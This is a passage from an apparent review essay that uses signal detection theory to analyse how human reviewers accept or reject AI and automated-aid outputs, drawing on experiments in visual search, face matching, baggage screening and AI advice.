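The sluggish use of automated aids that Bartlett and McCarley describe has exceptions. In some of the studies that Meyer and Kuchar review, people kept following an aid whose output was unrelated to the truth. In another, participants listened for a sound while a light signalled when the sound was likely, and they generally gave the light too little weight. But when the light was highly reliable, they seemed to pay less attention to the sound, even though the sound alone still allowed more accurate judgments than the light alone.

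A sluggish reviewer keeps the threshold too close to the halfway point, so whether they reject or approve too much depends on where the best threshold, c\*, lies. If errors are rare and missing one is as harmful as rejecting a correct output, c\* is strongly positive and the reviewer rejects too much. If missed errors are harmful enough to make c\* negative, the reviewer approves too readily.

### When errors are rare

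Visual search experiments have repeatedly shown that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe and colleagues found that misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the threshold for reporting one became much stricter, by an average of 1.80 on a standardised scale that differs from the scale of c. Sensitivity did not reliably change. The average shift may be exaggerated, because smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, a possible sign of publication bias. Fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

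By the formula for c\*, the best threshold moves in the same direction, although this shift resembles a failure of vigilance. Suppose an observer with a d′ of 3 uses the halfway point when half the images contain a target, and misses 7% of targets. If both mistakes are equally bad, the best c at a target rate of 1% is 1.53, which means missing 51% of targets. An observer who missed only 30% would have moved the threshold about two-thirds of the way. The same shift can be too small if the mistakes are equally bad, and dangerously lenient if a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

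Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments where people learned after every trial whether they were right. In some categorisation tasks without feedback, people shifted the other way and began to count borderline cases as examples of the rare category. A reviewer who looks for something vague, such as an unfair tone, might similarly become stricter as clear examples disappear.

Reviewers usually receive one-sided feedback, because false rejections are discovered more often than missed errors. This could plausibly make them more lenient, but the meta-analysis had no category for such feedback.

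Adding reviewers does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, and the students knew this, they missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous cells. Majority votes among seven students missed even more, because a vote usually repeats a mistake that most people make. Reviewers who share a lenient threshold could likewise miss more bad outputs as a group than individually if rejecting an output requires a majority.

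### What happens as the system improves

As a system makes fewer errors, c\* rises, and reviewers who notice the improvement also become more lenient. Their threshold can still be wrong if they respond differently to error rates and to costs. For example, they encounter the error rate every day but may know the costs only from a training course.

Suppose a missed error costs ten times as much as a false rejection, and a reviewer with a d′ of 1.80 makes 60% of the adjustment that the error rate requires but only 20% of the one that the costs require. These percentages are invented to show how the two tendencies can combine.

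| System error rate | Best c | Reviewer's c | Share of errors missed | Errors missed per 100,000 outputs | Correct outputs rejected per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.06 | 0.48 | 34% | 3,360 | 7,590 |
| 1% | 1.27 | 1.28 | 65% | 650 | 1,460 |
| 0.1% | 2.56 | 2.05 | 87% | 87 | 160 |

The reviewer is too lenient at first, about right when 1% of outputs are wrong, and too strict when 0.1% are. The number of missed errors falls by more than 97%, but an organisation that looked only at the share of errors missed would conclude that the reviewer had steadily become worse. At the lowest error rate, the reviewer catches 13 errors but wrongly rejects 160 correct outputs, which is worse than approving everything even if a missed error counts ten times as much as a false rejection.

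This conclusion depends on the consequences of the reviewer's mistakes staying the same. An organisation may give a more reliable system more important work, which would make a missed error more harmful and lower c\* again. The remaining errors may also be subtler, which would reduce the reviewer's d′.

Some evidence comes from people checking AI outputs, but it does not clearly show a change in threshold. Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, asked people to decide whether an image contained a T among similar L-like shapes. A simulated AI drew a box around the supposed T. In one experiment with 208 people, the AI's accuracy ranged from 50% to 95% across groups. When the AI boxed an L in an image without a T, participants only had to look inside the box to notice the error. They almost always noticed the error when the AI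 was right half the time, but significantly less often when it was right 95% of the time. Each participant in the 95% group saw only two such errors, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

In a second experiment with 587 people, the AI's accuracy had no significant effect on how many errors participants noticed if they saw only one type of AI error. Among those who saw a mixture of errors that were mostly false boxes, participants with a 90% accurate AI noticed more of the false boxes than those with a 70% accurate one.

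The response times suggest lapses. People who accepted a false box answered faster than people who rejected one, and the gap grew with the AI's accuracy in the groups that saw only false boxes. Five people in the 70% accuracy group accepted all or nearly all of the false boxes, compared with 11 in the 90% group. These people probably stopped checking.

Matzen and colleagues also told some participants that one type of image mattered most. This had little effect on how often they noticed false boxes, although stressing the images without a T helped people find targets that the AI had missed. Participants seem to have been slow to adjust to the consequences of errors, but this is a weak test because the instructions did not change what participants earned.

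### Who sets the costs

Meyer and Kuchar's analysis assumes that the person's payoffs match those of the whole system. A reviewer's payoffs can be quite different. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, note that bank employees who handle fraud alerts also consider their supervisor's trust, their professional status and their reputation.

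Suppose A's employer considers a missed error ten times as bad as a false rejection, but A has to write a justification for every rejection and rarely hears about a missed error. The two mistakes may then be about equally unpleasant for A, which would make a c of 1.15 close to ideal for A. A would be responding sensibly to the wrong incentives, like the Polish employment advisers whose managers discouraged overrides. An organisation should therefore check how much trouble a rejection causes the reviewer before concluding that the reviewer is biased.

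Even an organisation with well-chosen incentives has to decide whose burdens and risks to count. CREATE's *Scurich SDT project Final Report* (2022) discusses algorithms that help to decide which airline passengers to screen more closely or put on a watch list. The scores of dangerous and harmless people overlap however accurate the algorithm is, so somebody has to choose a threshold. A stricter threshold burdens more harmless passengers but reduces the risk to other people.

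Swets and colleagues describe the same trade-off in mammography. In their illustration, following up every woman whose probability of cancer is above 5% finds 80 of 100 cancers and raises a false alarm for 20 of 100 healthy women. Lowering the threshold to 2% finds 95 cancers but raises 50 false alarms. By the 1/(1 + R) rule, the first threshold is best if a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and the second if it is 49 times as bad. A woman considering screening does not know whether she has cancer, so she can weigh both risks for herself. Taxpayers and benefit claimants may never agree on a ratio, because they already know which side of the trade-off they are on.

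The formula also adds up harms to different people. At a ratio of 10, it counts one family's lost benefit as equal to ten other families' delayed payments. Someone who thinks that no number of short delays can justify a family losing its home will reject that calculation. Estimates of d′ and c can't settle this disagreement.

If the harm from reviewers' mistakes differs between types of output, using one threshold for all of them does unnecessary harm. Suppose half the outputs are refusals and half are awards, and 10% of each are wrong. Suppose also that missing a wrongful refusal is 30 times as bad as a false rejection, and missing an overpayment is 3 times as bad. A reviewer with a d′ of 1.80 should then use a c of −0.67 for refusals and 0.61 for awards. Compared with one threshold based on the average harm of a miss, this reduces the harm per 1,000 outputs from the equivalent of 436 false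 rejections to 359. An organisation could go further and ask reviewers to approve outputs less readily when the claimant has no savings. That would treat claimants differently, so the organisation should make the choice openly rather than leave it to each reviewer.

Some organisations may prefer not to name a ratio. Swets and colleagues mention that they could instead fix an acceptable false-alarm rate, such as 10%, and catch as many errors as possible within it. For a reviewer with a d′ of 1.80, this means a c of 0.38. But the limit still implies that a missed error is about 4.5 times as serious as a false alarm when 10% of outputs are wrong, and about 50 times as serious when 1% are. If an organisation keeps the limit while the system improves this much, it in effect treats missed errors as 11 times as serious as before.

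A reviewer's threshold can often be judged without knowing exactly how much worse a missed error is than a false rejection. A's confidence ratings show that A's present threshold is best only if a missed error is less than 3.75 times as bad as a false rejection. People who disagree about whether it is 5 or 50 times as bad can still agree that A approves too readily.

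## What studies have found about reviewers' sensitivity and bias

In experiments, people who disagree with an AI usually keep their own answer, whether the AI is right or wrong. Berger and colleagues analysed ten existing datasets in which 1,229 people made 41,809 yes-or-no decisions. Dermatologists judged skin lesions, and endoscopists judged growths filmed during colonoscopies. Other participants looked for deepfakes, false headlines or fake hotel reviews, decided whether beer and book reviews were positive, or predicted which offenders would be rearrested.

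When their own judgement differed from the AI's, people adopted the AI's answer 34% of the time if it was correct and 20% of the time if it was wrong. They therefore rejected 80% of the wrong outputs and 66% of the correct ones:

**d′ = z(0.80) − z(0.66) = 0.84 − 0.41 = 0.43**

**c = −½(0.84 + 0.41) = −0.63**

A d′ of 0.43 means that people could barely tell good advice from bad, and the negative c means that they leaned towards rejecting it. This leaning lowered their accuracy because the AI was right in most disagreements. Out of every 100 cases, there were about 21 disagreements in which the AI was correct and 13 in which it was wrong. If rejecting good advice is as bad as accepting bad advice, the best c for someone with this d′ is about +1.1.

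The hotel reviews are the clearest example. The AI identified 87% of them correctly. People working alone identified 51%, about what they would get by guessing, so they would have done far better by copying the AI.

### Asking a second person instead

Berger and colleagues compared AI advice with a procedure they call the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and the AI judge the case independently, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this by pairing people who had judged the same case without advice.

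The procedure was on average 4.45 percentage points more accurate than advice, with a 95% interval from 3.73 to 5.27. It was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 points, although in four of them the interval included zero. It was also more accurate than advice with an explanation in 11 of 16 further comparisons. The three comparisons in which it was less accurate all involved the hotel reviews, where the human tiebreaker did little better than chance.

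Berger and colleagues attribute the difference to people distinguishing poorly between correct and incorrect advice and following too little of it. The average rates mainly support the second explanation. Tiebreakers rejected 47% of the AI's wrong answers and 29% of its correct ones, which gives a d′ of 0.48 and a c of 0.31. They were hardly better than the advised people at telling wrong answers from correct ones, but they sided with the AI much more often.

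Of the 34 disagreements in every 100 cases, the advised people resolved about 17.5 correctly and the tiebreakers about 21. The advised people would have resolved about 21.5 with the same d′ of 0.43 and the best threshold. With their actual threshold, they would have needed a d′ of about 1.05 to match the tiebreakers. Always adopting the AI's answer would also have resolved 21 correctly, so on average the tiebreakers added little to the AI's accuracy, though the results varied between datasets.

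This procedure may not suit an organisation that wants people to catch the AI's mistakes. It was 10.4 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right, but 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. If those two differences stayed the same, it would be less accurate than advice once the AI's accuracy fell below about 53%. Even at 77%, advice would be the better choice if accepting a wrong output did more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a correct one.

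The procedure also takes more work. It needed 1.20 to 1.49 people per case, depending on the dataset, and averaged about 1.34. For 1,000 cases, that means roughly 340 extra judgements for 45 more correct decisions, or nearly eight for each additional correct decision. The first person also has to judge every case without the AI's help.

How well the procedure works depends heavily on the tiebreaker. In the datasets where the same people worked with and without advice, the procedure with a highly accurate tiebreaker beat advice by 17 points for the weakest participants and 5.6 points for the strongest. With a weak tiebreaker, it was between 1 and 3.3 points worse than advice. Berger and colleagues suggest using senior staff as tiebreakers, since only a minority of cases reach them.

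### Problems with the averages

The d′ of 0.43 may understate a typical person's sensitivity. Berger and colleagues averaged people's acceptance rates before calculating d′, which usually gives a lower value when people have different thresholds.

In four of the datasets, which contain about half of the decisions, one group worked with advice and another without it. No participant in these studies answered both before and after seeing the advice, so the researchers had to infer acceptance by comparing the groups. If 40% of the unadvised group disagreed with the AI about a case and 30% of the advised group did, a quarter of the people who would have disagreed seem to have accepted the advice.

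This method has two biases. If everyone in the unadvised group agreed with the AI, the researchers set the acceptance rate for that case to zero, even though there was nobody to persuade. Suppose half of those who would disagree accept correct advice, but a fifth of the correct cases have nobody who would disagree. The average acceptance rate is then 40% instead of 50%. Such cases are probably more common when the AI is right, so this rule would make people look worse at recognising good advice. The other bias inflates acceptance. If the advised group agreed with the AI less often than the unadvised group, the researchers recorded zero instead of a negative number. Chance differences between the groups could therefore look like acceptance even if the advice had no effect.

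In the other six datasets, the same people gave the first and final answers, but these datasets also have flaws. The endoscopists gave their two answers at least two weeks apart, and a doctor who sees the same video twice may change their mind without any advice.

Some of the "wrong advice" gave little guidance either way. In the headline study, ChatGPT 3.5 responded "unsure" to 65% of the true headlines, and Berger and colleagues followed the original researchers in counting those responses as errors. These responses account for about 13 of the AI's 19 errors in that dataset, which supplied more decisions than any other.

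Leaving out the cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start has the largest effect. The reported averages allow a rough estimate of the results with these cases included. Of every 100 AI outputs, 77 were correct and 23 were wrong, and people initially agreed with about 56 of the correct ones and 10 of the wrong ones. The next table assumes, as Berger and colleagues do in their model, that people keep an answer the AI agrees with.

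| Procedure | Cases counted | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Disagreements | 80% | 66% | 0.43 | −0.63 |
| Advice | All | 45% | 18% | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Tiebreaker | Disagreements | 47% | 29% | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Tiebreaker | All | 27% | 8% | 0.79 | 1.02 |

When every case is counted, the advised people show an approval bias of 0.52 instead of a bias against the AI. But on either count, they behaved as if missing an AI error were slightly more than twice as bad as rejecting a correct output.

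### Seven ways to combine two judgements

Other researchers have studied how much of the information in the person's and the aid's judgements reaches the final answer. In the experiments with blue and orange dots, Bartlett and McCarley compared people's aided performance with seven models, ranging from the statistical ideal to a coin flip. The signal in these models is an orange image, so d′ measures the quality of the final answer, not how well people detect the aid's errors.

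In the table, d′_P is the person's sensitivity when working alone and d′_A is the aid's. HR_P and HR_A are their hit rates, and R is the aid's overall accuracy. Where a formula gives a hit rate, the same formula with false-alarm rates in place of hit rates gives the false-alarm rate, and d′ is calculated from the two results.

| Model | How the person uses the aid | Formula | Predicted d′ | Average overestimate |
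|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Averages the two strengths of evidence, giving the better source more weight | d′ = √(d′_P² + d′_A²) | 3.72 | 1.00 |
| Uniform weighting | Averages them with equal weight | d′ = (d′_P + d′_A)/√2 | 3.68 | 0.92 |
| Best contingent criterion | Moves the threshold as far as the aid's verdict warrants | Given below | 3.37 | 0.69 |
| Either one | Answers "orange" if either of them does | HR = 1 − (1 − HR_P)(1 − HR_A) | 3.23 | 0.46 |
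| Best decides | Leaves every decision to whichever is more sensitive | d′ = max(d′_P, d′_A) | 3.00 | 0.29 |
| Probability matching | Defers with a probability equal to the aid's accuracy | HR = R·HR_A + (1 − R)·HR_P | 2.93 | 0.11 |
| Coin flip | Settles each disagreement at random | HR = ½(HR_A + HR_P) | 2.55 | −0.27 |

The predictions are for an unbiased person with a d′ of 2.2, roughly the participants' average, and an aid with a d′ of 3. The last column shows how far each model overestimated the participants' actual performance.

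For the contingent criterion model, let c₊ and c₋ be the person's thresholds after the aid answers "orange" and "blue". If p is the probability that the image is orange given the aid's answer, the best threshold is ln[(1 − p)/p]/d′_P. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* gives the resulting rates:

**HR = HR_A·Φ(d′_P/2 − c₊) + (1 − HR_A)·Φ(d′_P/2 − c₋)**

**FAR = FAR_A·Φ(−d′_P/2 − c₊) + (1 − FAR_A)·Φ(−d′_P/2 − c₋)**

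Each line averages over the aid's two answers, weighted by how often the aid gives them. The same supplement includes a shortcut by Meyer and Kuchar, √(d′_P² + d′_A² − 0.3·d′_P·d′_A), which assumes the aid's threshold is ideal. For this example, the shortcut gives 3.44, close to the exact value of 3.37.

Bartlett and McCarley analysed the judgements of 108 people across three experiments. Each person judged 100 images alone and 100 with the aid, and learned after every image whether they had been right. The task was hard because the dominant colour filled only about 52% of each image. The researchers told all participants that the aid was right 93% of the time. The aid gave only its verdict in one experiment, and also showed how strong its evidence was in the other two.

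The aid raised people's d′ by an average of 0.54, to about 2.7. They answered correctly about 90% of the time, which was still less often than if they had copied the aid. Showing them how strong the aid's evidence was made no detectable difference, although they could have followed the simple rule of deferring to the aid when its evidence was strong and trusting themselves when it was weak. Awarding points for correct answers did not clearly help either.

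Probability matching came closest to predicting people's sensitivity, but it predicted much larger threshold shifts than they made. When Bartlett and McCarley fitted a contingent criterion model with freely varying thresholds, the typical threshold was −0.54 after "orange" and 0.60 after "blue", while the best values would have been about −1.19 and 1.19. With the aid's error as the signal, these thresholds amount to an approval bias of about 0.57, compared with an ideal of 1.19. A person with a d′ of 2.2 and this bias rejects about 70% of the aid's errors and 5% of its correct answers, while an ideal user would reject 46% and 1%. Under-using a good aid can therefore mean catching more of its errors but rejecting too many of its correct answers.

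That conversion assumes people moved a threshold. A model in which they sometimes followed the aid regardless of what they saw fitted the data just as well. In later experiments on a numerical task, *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* found that a mixture of the two strategies fitted best. If reviewers do the same, their measured d′ understates how well they can recognise errors.

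The inefficiency may be specific to working with machines. McCarley (2020) reports in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* that people working with an automated aid were substantially less efficient than pairs of people working together.

### Better aids, larger losses

People use an automated aid less efficiently as it becomes more reliable. Bartlett and McCarley (2021), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, tested aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. Only the 85% and 96% aids improved people's performance. But performance was close to the best possible with the 60% aid and far below the best possible with the 96% aid.

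The formulas show why this can happen without any change in attitude. Compared with using the best contingent criterion, someone with a d′ of 2.2 who completely ignores a yes-or-no aid loses only 0.04 of d′ if the aid is right 60% of the time. The loss rises to 0.59 if the aid is right 85% of the time and 1.54 if it is right 96% of the time.

The same inefficiency appears with more realistic images. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2022), participants used a 93% accurate aid to look for a knife in coloured X-rays of luggage. Their performance came closest to the coin-flip model, the least efficient one tested. It stayed similar when the researchers changed how common the knives were, how certain participants could be about what to look for, and the timing of the aid's output.

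The most detailed evidence comes from face matching. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, asked people whether two photographs showed the same person. Participants judged 84 pairs unaided, and some then judged 84 more with a simulated recognition system. Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, reanalysed these experiments and found that aided performance was again closest to the least efficient models.

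The next table applies the coin-flip formula to the average d′ in six of the conditions, assuming no bias.

| System's accuracy | People alone | System alone | Coin-flip prediction | People with the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97.6% | 1.67 | 3.96 | 2.42 | 2.34 |
| 97.6%, with a similarity score | 1.63 | 3.96 | 2.39 | 2.52 |
| 92.9% | 1.70 | 2.93 | 2.21 | 2.28 |
| 92.9%, accuracy not disclosed | 1.55 | 2.93 | 2.11 | 2.08 |
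| 54.8% | 1.51 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 1.43 |
| 54.8%, accuracy not disclosed | 1.57 | 0.24 | 0.86 | 1.48 |

The coin-flip formula predicts results very well when the system is accurate, but it fails badly when the system is little better than chance. People largely disregarded the poor system, even when they had been told only that it would be right on "most" trials, so they evidently notice something about a system's quality. The formula is therefore useful for forecasting results with good systems, but it is unlikely to describe how people actually decide.

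With the 97.6% accurate system, participants made the right decision on about 70 of the 84 pairs. The system was wrong on only two pairs, so participants must have overruled between 14% and 17% of its correct decisions, despite knowing how accurate it was. They also became less accurate on the pairs that the system got wrong. In the last experiment, one version of the system erred only on pairs that more than 89% of people judge correctly when working alone. Participants still often failed to correct these errors, and they overruled many of the system's correct decisions.

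### Airport screeners and students

Professionals may use an aid differently from non-professionals. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) compared 30 certified airport screeners with 30 students. Both groups looked for guns and knives in 265 greyscale X-ray images, half of which contained one. Half of each group had an aid that could either just report a possible target or also draw a frame around it. Participants could turn the aid off. The signal was the weapon, so a positive c here means a tendency to answer "no weapon".

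| Group | Aid | d′ | c | Weapons reported | False alarms | d_a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners | No | 2.29 | 0.43 | 76% | 6% | 2.01 |
| Screeners | Yes | 2.33 | 0.17 | 84% | 9% | 2.18 |
| Students | No | 1.15 | 0.63 | 48% | 11% | 0.81 |
| Students | Yes | 1.49 | 0.30 | 67% | 15% | 1.30 |

The paper reports d′ and c, and the last three columns are calculated from their averages. The aid made both groups significantly more willing to report a weapon. Chavaillaz and colleagues write in their discussion that participants with the aid reported fewer targets, but the values of c imply that they reported more.

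The aid significantly improved the students' d′ but not the screeners'. The difference in improvement between the groups narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06), so this does not establish that the aid helped the students more.

Measuring sensitivity with d′ may also hide a benefit for the screeners. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, point to evidence that d_a with a slope of 0.6 is more valid than d′ for this kind of task. At that slope, the screeners' greater readiness to report a target would lower their d′ and could have cancelled out a real improvement. Their d_a rises by about 0.16, compared with 0.04 for d′. The d_a increase is calculated from group averages, so it can't show whether the gain is more than chance.

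The study also reports how often people overruled the aid. The aid never missed a weapon, so its "no target" message was always correct, but students overruled that message 12% of the time and screeners 4%. These are false-alarm rates if the signal is an error by the aid. There is no matching hit rate because the message was never wrong. When the aid reported a target, students agreed 58% of the time and screeners 76%, but the published averages do not separate correct reports from false ones. The screeners' figures also exclude three people who had turned the aid off.

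Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that screeners judged the aid's reliability better because of their experience. Expertise had a less clear effect in the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, where strong and weak performers did not differ systematically in how they used advice.

### Too much approval or too little

These results seem to contradict the common worry that people approve whatever a machine proposes. Part of the contradiction comes from which cases are counted, since the people who rejected two-thirds of the correct advice they disagreed with also show a bias toward approval when all cases are included. A fairer comparison counts cases the same way in each study and compares c with its best value. The next table does this for the experiments in which the aid's error can serve as the signal, including three from earlier sections: Pearson and colleagues on synthetic faces,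 *EduPanel* on teaching videos, and Morisset and colleagues on fetal ultrasound.

| Study | System error rate | d′ | c | Best c if both mistakes are equally bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson and colleagues | 50% | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0 |
| *EduPanel* | 25% | 1.13 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| Berger and colleagues | 23% | 0.80 | 0.52 | 1.52 |
| Morisset and colleagues | 12% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Bartlett and McCarley | 7% | 2.2 | 0.57 | 1.19 |

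Reviewers in all five studies leaned towards approval, but by this standard they leaned too far only in the study in the first row, where the guidance was no better than chance. In the other four, they approved less readily than they should have. Several of these values are rough conversions, and five studies of such different tasks are too few to establish a general rule. But the results fit the idea that people give moderate weight to almost any aid, and so rely too much on bad aids and too little on good ones.

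Carragher and Hancock describe two earlier face-matching studies that also found people too willing to accept a system's decisions. The fictitious system was right 60% of the time in one study and 50% in the other. But Carragher and Hancock's own participants were more discerning, since a system that was right 55% of the time did not significantly reduce their accuracy.

An aid's overall accuracy can also be a poor guide to how much to trust each verdict. Huegli (2021), in *Automation Reliability, Human–Machine System Performance, and Operator Compliance*, explains that frequent false alarms can lead airport screeners to ignore alarms, and that compliance depends on how often an alarm is right. If 10 of 10,000 bags contain explosives, and a system flags nine of them along with 5% of the harmless bags, it is right about 95% of the time, but fewer than 2% of its alarms are genuine. Screeners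 therefore have good reason to doubt its alarms, but almost never have good reason to doubt an "all clear".

Whether people approve too much also depends on how bad each kind of error is. The physicians in the ultrasound study behaved as if missing an AI error were about twice as bad as rejecting a correct output. If a hospital considers a missed error ten times as bad, their best c is about −0.3, compared with 1.8 when the two errors are equally bad, and an approval bias of 1.2 is far too high.

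Low sensitivity makes people seem to trust the AI too much when only its errors are considered, and too little when only its correct answers are. In the all-case estimate for the ten datasets, people accepted 55% of the AI's errors and rejected 18% of its correct answers.

In most of these experiments, participants also had to give their own answer to every case, and agreeing with the aid usually took as much effort as disagreeing, which probably made them approve less often than they would in office work. For a caseworker with a long queue, approving may be much quicker than rejecting. A person with an approval bias of 0.5 in the laboratory could therefore have a much larger one at work, partly because of lapses they had little reason to make in the laboratory.

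## What changes sensitivity and what changes the criterion

Organisations can change what reviewers see, when they see it and what they know about the system. In experiments so far, most of these changes altered how readily people followed the system. There is less evidence that any of them helped people recognise its errors, partly because most researchers defined the signal as something other than a system error.

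### Recommending an answer or only showing the evidence

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports an experiment in which 290 people judged whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. GPT-4 had generated the AI's answers in advance, and 70% were right. One group worked without AI, and each of the others used one of four designs.

| What participants saw | Change in c compared with no AI |
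|---|---|
| A recommendation | −0.19 |
| A recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
| A recommendation with tools for exploring other interpretations | −0.21 |
| Tools for exploring the evidence, but no recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

All three designs that included a recommendation lowered the amount of evidence people needed before they said a theme was present. Neither sensitivity (d′) nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the designs. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had roughly the same threshold as people without AI, but they took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who saw only a recommendation.

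The baseline c was 1.16, a strong tendency to answer "no theme", so the recommendations lowered the threshold and moved people closer to neutral (c = 0). Benk and Miller call the lower threshold a "hidden bias", but whether it was harmful depends on how common the themes were and how bad each kind of mistake was.

The signal here was the theme, not the AI's error, so a lower c does not necessarily mean a greater approval bias. Suppose the AI missed themes as often as it invented them. Someone who copied all its answers would have a c of 0, and someone who copied a few would have one between 0 and 1.16. But a person could also lower c by ignoring the AI and answering "theme" more readily. That person would accept more of the AI's "theme" answers and reject more of its "no theme" answers, and on average would defer no more than before. Calculating separate criteria for the AI's two answers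 would distinguish these cases.

Participants with more knowledge of the task had a higher d′, but their c was no different. Benk and Miller infer that experts are as susceptible to the shift as novices. That may be true, but a similar average c is weak evidence for it, because the recommendations could still have shifted the two groups' criteria by different amounts.

### Showing how the system reached its output

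Explanations might help reviewers notice a system's mistakes. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 193 people were asked to choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. An automated aid recommended one and displayed scores for each vehicle's speed, fuel use and risk of discovery. A more transparent version also showed how the aid had adjusted those scores for hazards such as thunderstorms. Participants accepted or rejected the recommendation and judged whether the aid's information was accurate.

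With the more transparent display, people handled 94% of the correct recommendations properly, up from 88%, and took 13.5 seconds instead of 18 to make a correct decision. But they rejected no more of the wrong recommendations. When the aid was 90% reliable, they rejected 65% of the wrong ones with the more transparent display and 67% without it.

These results do not give an exact d′, because "properly" meant both accepting the recommendation and correctly judging the information behind it. If the whole improvement came from accepting more correct recommendations, F fell from 12% to 6% while H stayed at about two-thirds, which raised d′ from 1.6 to 2.0 and c from 0.37 to 0.56. Reviewers can therefore become more sensitive by rejecting fewer correct outputs, without catching more errors. If people only became better at judging the information, neither d′ nor c changed.

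Participants in *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* (2023) checked information that an AI had extracted, a task closer to ordinary review. One online experiment varied the information people received before they started, and another varied how the screen presented information while they worked. Both changes significantly affected how well people detected errors, so an organisation has reason to test its instructions as well as its screens.

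Researchers have also begun to apply signal detection analysis to language models acting as reviewers. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Accuracy* that longer descriptions of the checks behind a recommendation moved the criterion (c) towards rejection, while sensitivity (d′) stayed roughly the same.

### Telling people to be sceptical

The easiest remedy for excessive approval is to tell reviewers to be careful. Peters and Scharlau tested this with 131 people, who classified either geometric shapes or real and AI-generated pictures. Participants first worked without help, then classified the same images at least a day later with advice that supposedly came from an AI. The advice was about 90% accurate at first, and its accuracy fell to 75%, 60% and 45% in successive blocks before returning to 90%.

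All participants read that the AI was good but made some errors. Half the instructions also said that some errors could be obvious to humans, that intuition was a useful guide, and that participants should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. The published counts let us calculate sensitivity and the criterion directly, with wrong advice as the signal.

| Instruction | Wrong advice rejected | Correct advice rejected | d′ | c |
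|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 54.0% | 14.1% | 1.17 | 0.49 |
| Sceptical | 55.8% | 14.9% | 1.19 | 0.45 |
| Both groups together | 54.8% | 14.5% | 1.18 | 0.47 |

The sceptical instruction barely changed sensitivity and lowered the criterion by only 0.04. If reviewer A's criterion fell by the same amount, A would catch about two more of the 100 wrong outputs and reject about two more of the 900 correct ones.

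These participants also probably did not need to be more sceptical. About 20% of the advice was wrong, so if accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice are equally bad, the best c for someone with a d′ of 1.18 is about 1.16. The participants' c was 0.47, so by that standard they rejected advice too readily. Their final answers were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 79.7% if they had always copied the AI.

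Counting only cases where the person's earlier answer differed from the advice, people switched to the AI's answer 74% of the time when it was correct and 35% of the time when it was wrong. That gives a d′ of 1.05 and a c of 0.13. (The paper's overall table appears to have the "yes" and "no" columns for switching the wrong way round, so these figures come from its breakdown by instruction.)

### When d′ changes but ability does not

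Peters and Scharlau calculated d′ differently, treating the image's category as the signal and computing separate values for correct and wrong advice. Average d′ was 2.46 with correct advice and 0.28 with wrong advice. A shift in threshold can produce this gap, so the gap alone doesn't show that wrong advice makes people less able to tell the images apart.

Suppose a person separates real from fake images with a sensitivity of D, and moves the threshold by δ in favour of whatever the AI says. When the AI is right, the shift makes the person more likely to call fake images fake and less likely to call real ones fake. The distance between the two z-scores grows by δ on each side. When the AI is wrong, it shrinks by the same amount. Hence

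**with correct advice, d′ = D + 2δ**

**with wrong advice, d′ = D − 2δ**

The average of the two values is D, and a quarter of their difference is δ. For Peters and Scharlau's participants, D is 1.37 and δ is 0.55. Under the contingent criterion model, D and δ should match d′ and c when the AI's error is the signal. They are reasonably close to the d′ of 1.18 and c of 0.47 calculated from the counts. An exact match is unlikely because one calculation averages estimates for individuals and the other pools everyone's decisions.

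Compared with the neutral group, the group given the sceptical instruction gained 0.13 less d′ from correct advice, a difference whose 95% interval excluded zero. It also lost about 0.07 less from wrong advice, but that difference could easily be chance. By the formulas, these differences imply that δ was 0.05 lower and D only 0.03 lower. The sceptical group seems to have followed the AI very slightly less, and so lost some of the benefit of good advice.

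The same model can explain what happened when the AI deteriorated. If D and δ stay at 1.37 and 0.55, overall d′ should be about 2.1 when 90% of the advice is correct and 1.4 when 60% is. The observed values were 2.0 before the decline, 1.3 to 1.4 during it and 2.0 afterwards. Participants reported less trust once the advice became bad enough, and their trust did not recover when the advice improved. But their decisions were consistent with following the AI to the same degree throughout, so their reported trust would have given a manager a misleading picture of their reviewing.

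### Telling people how often the AI is wrong

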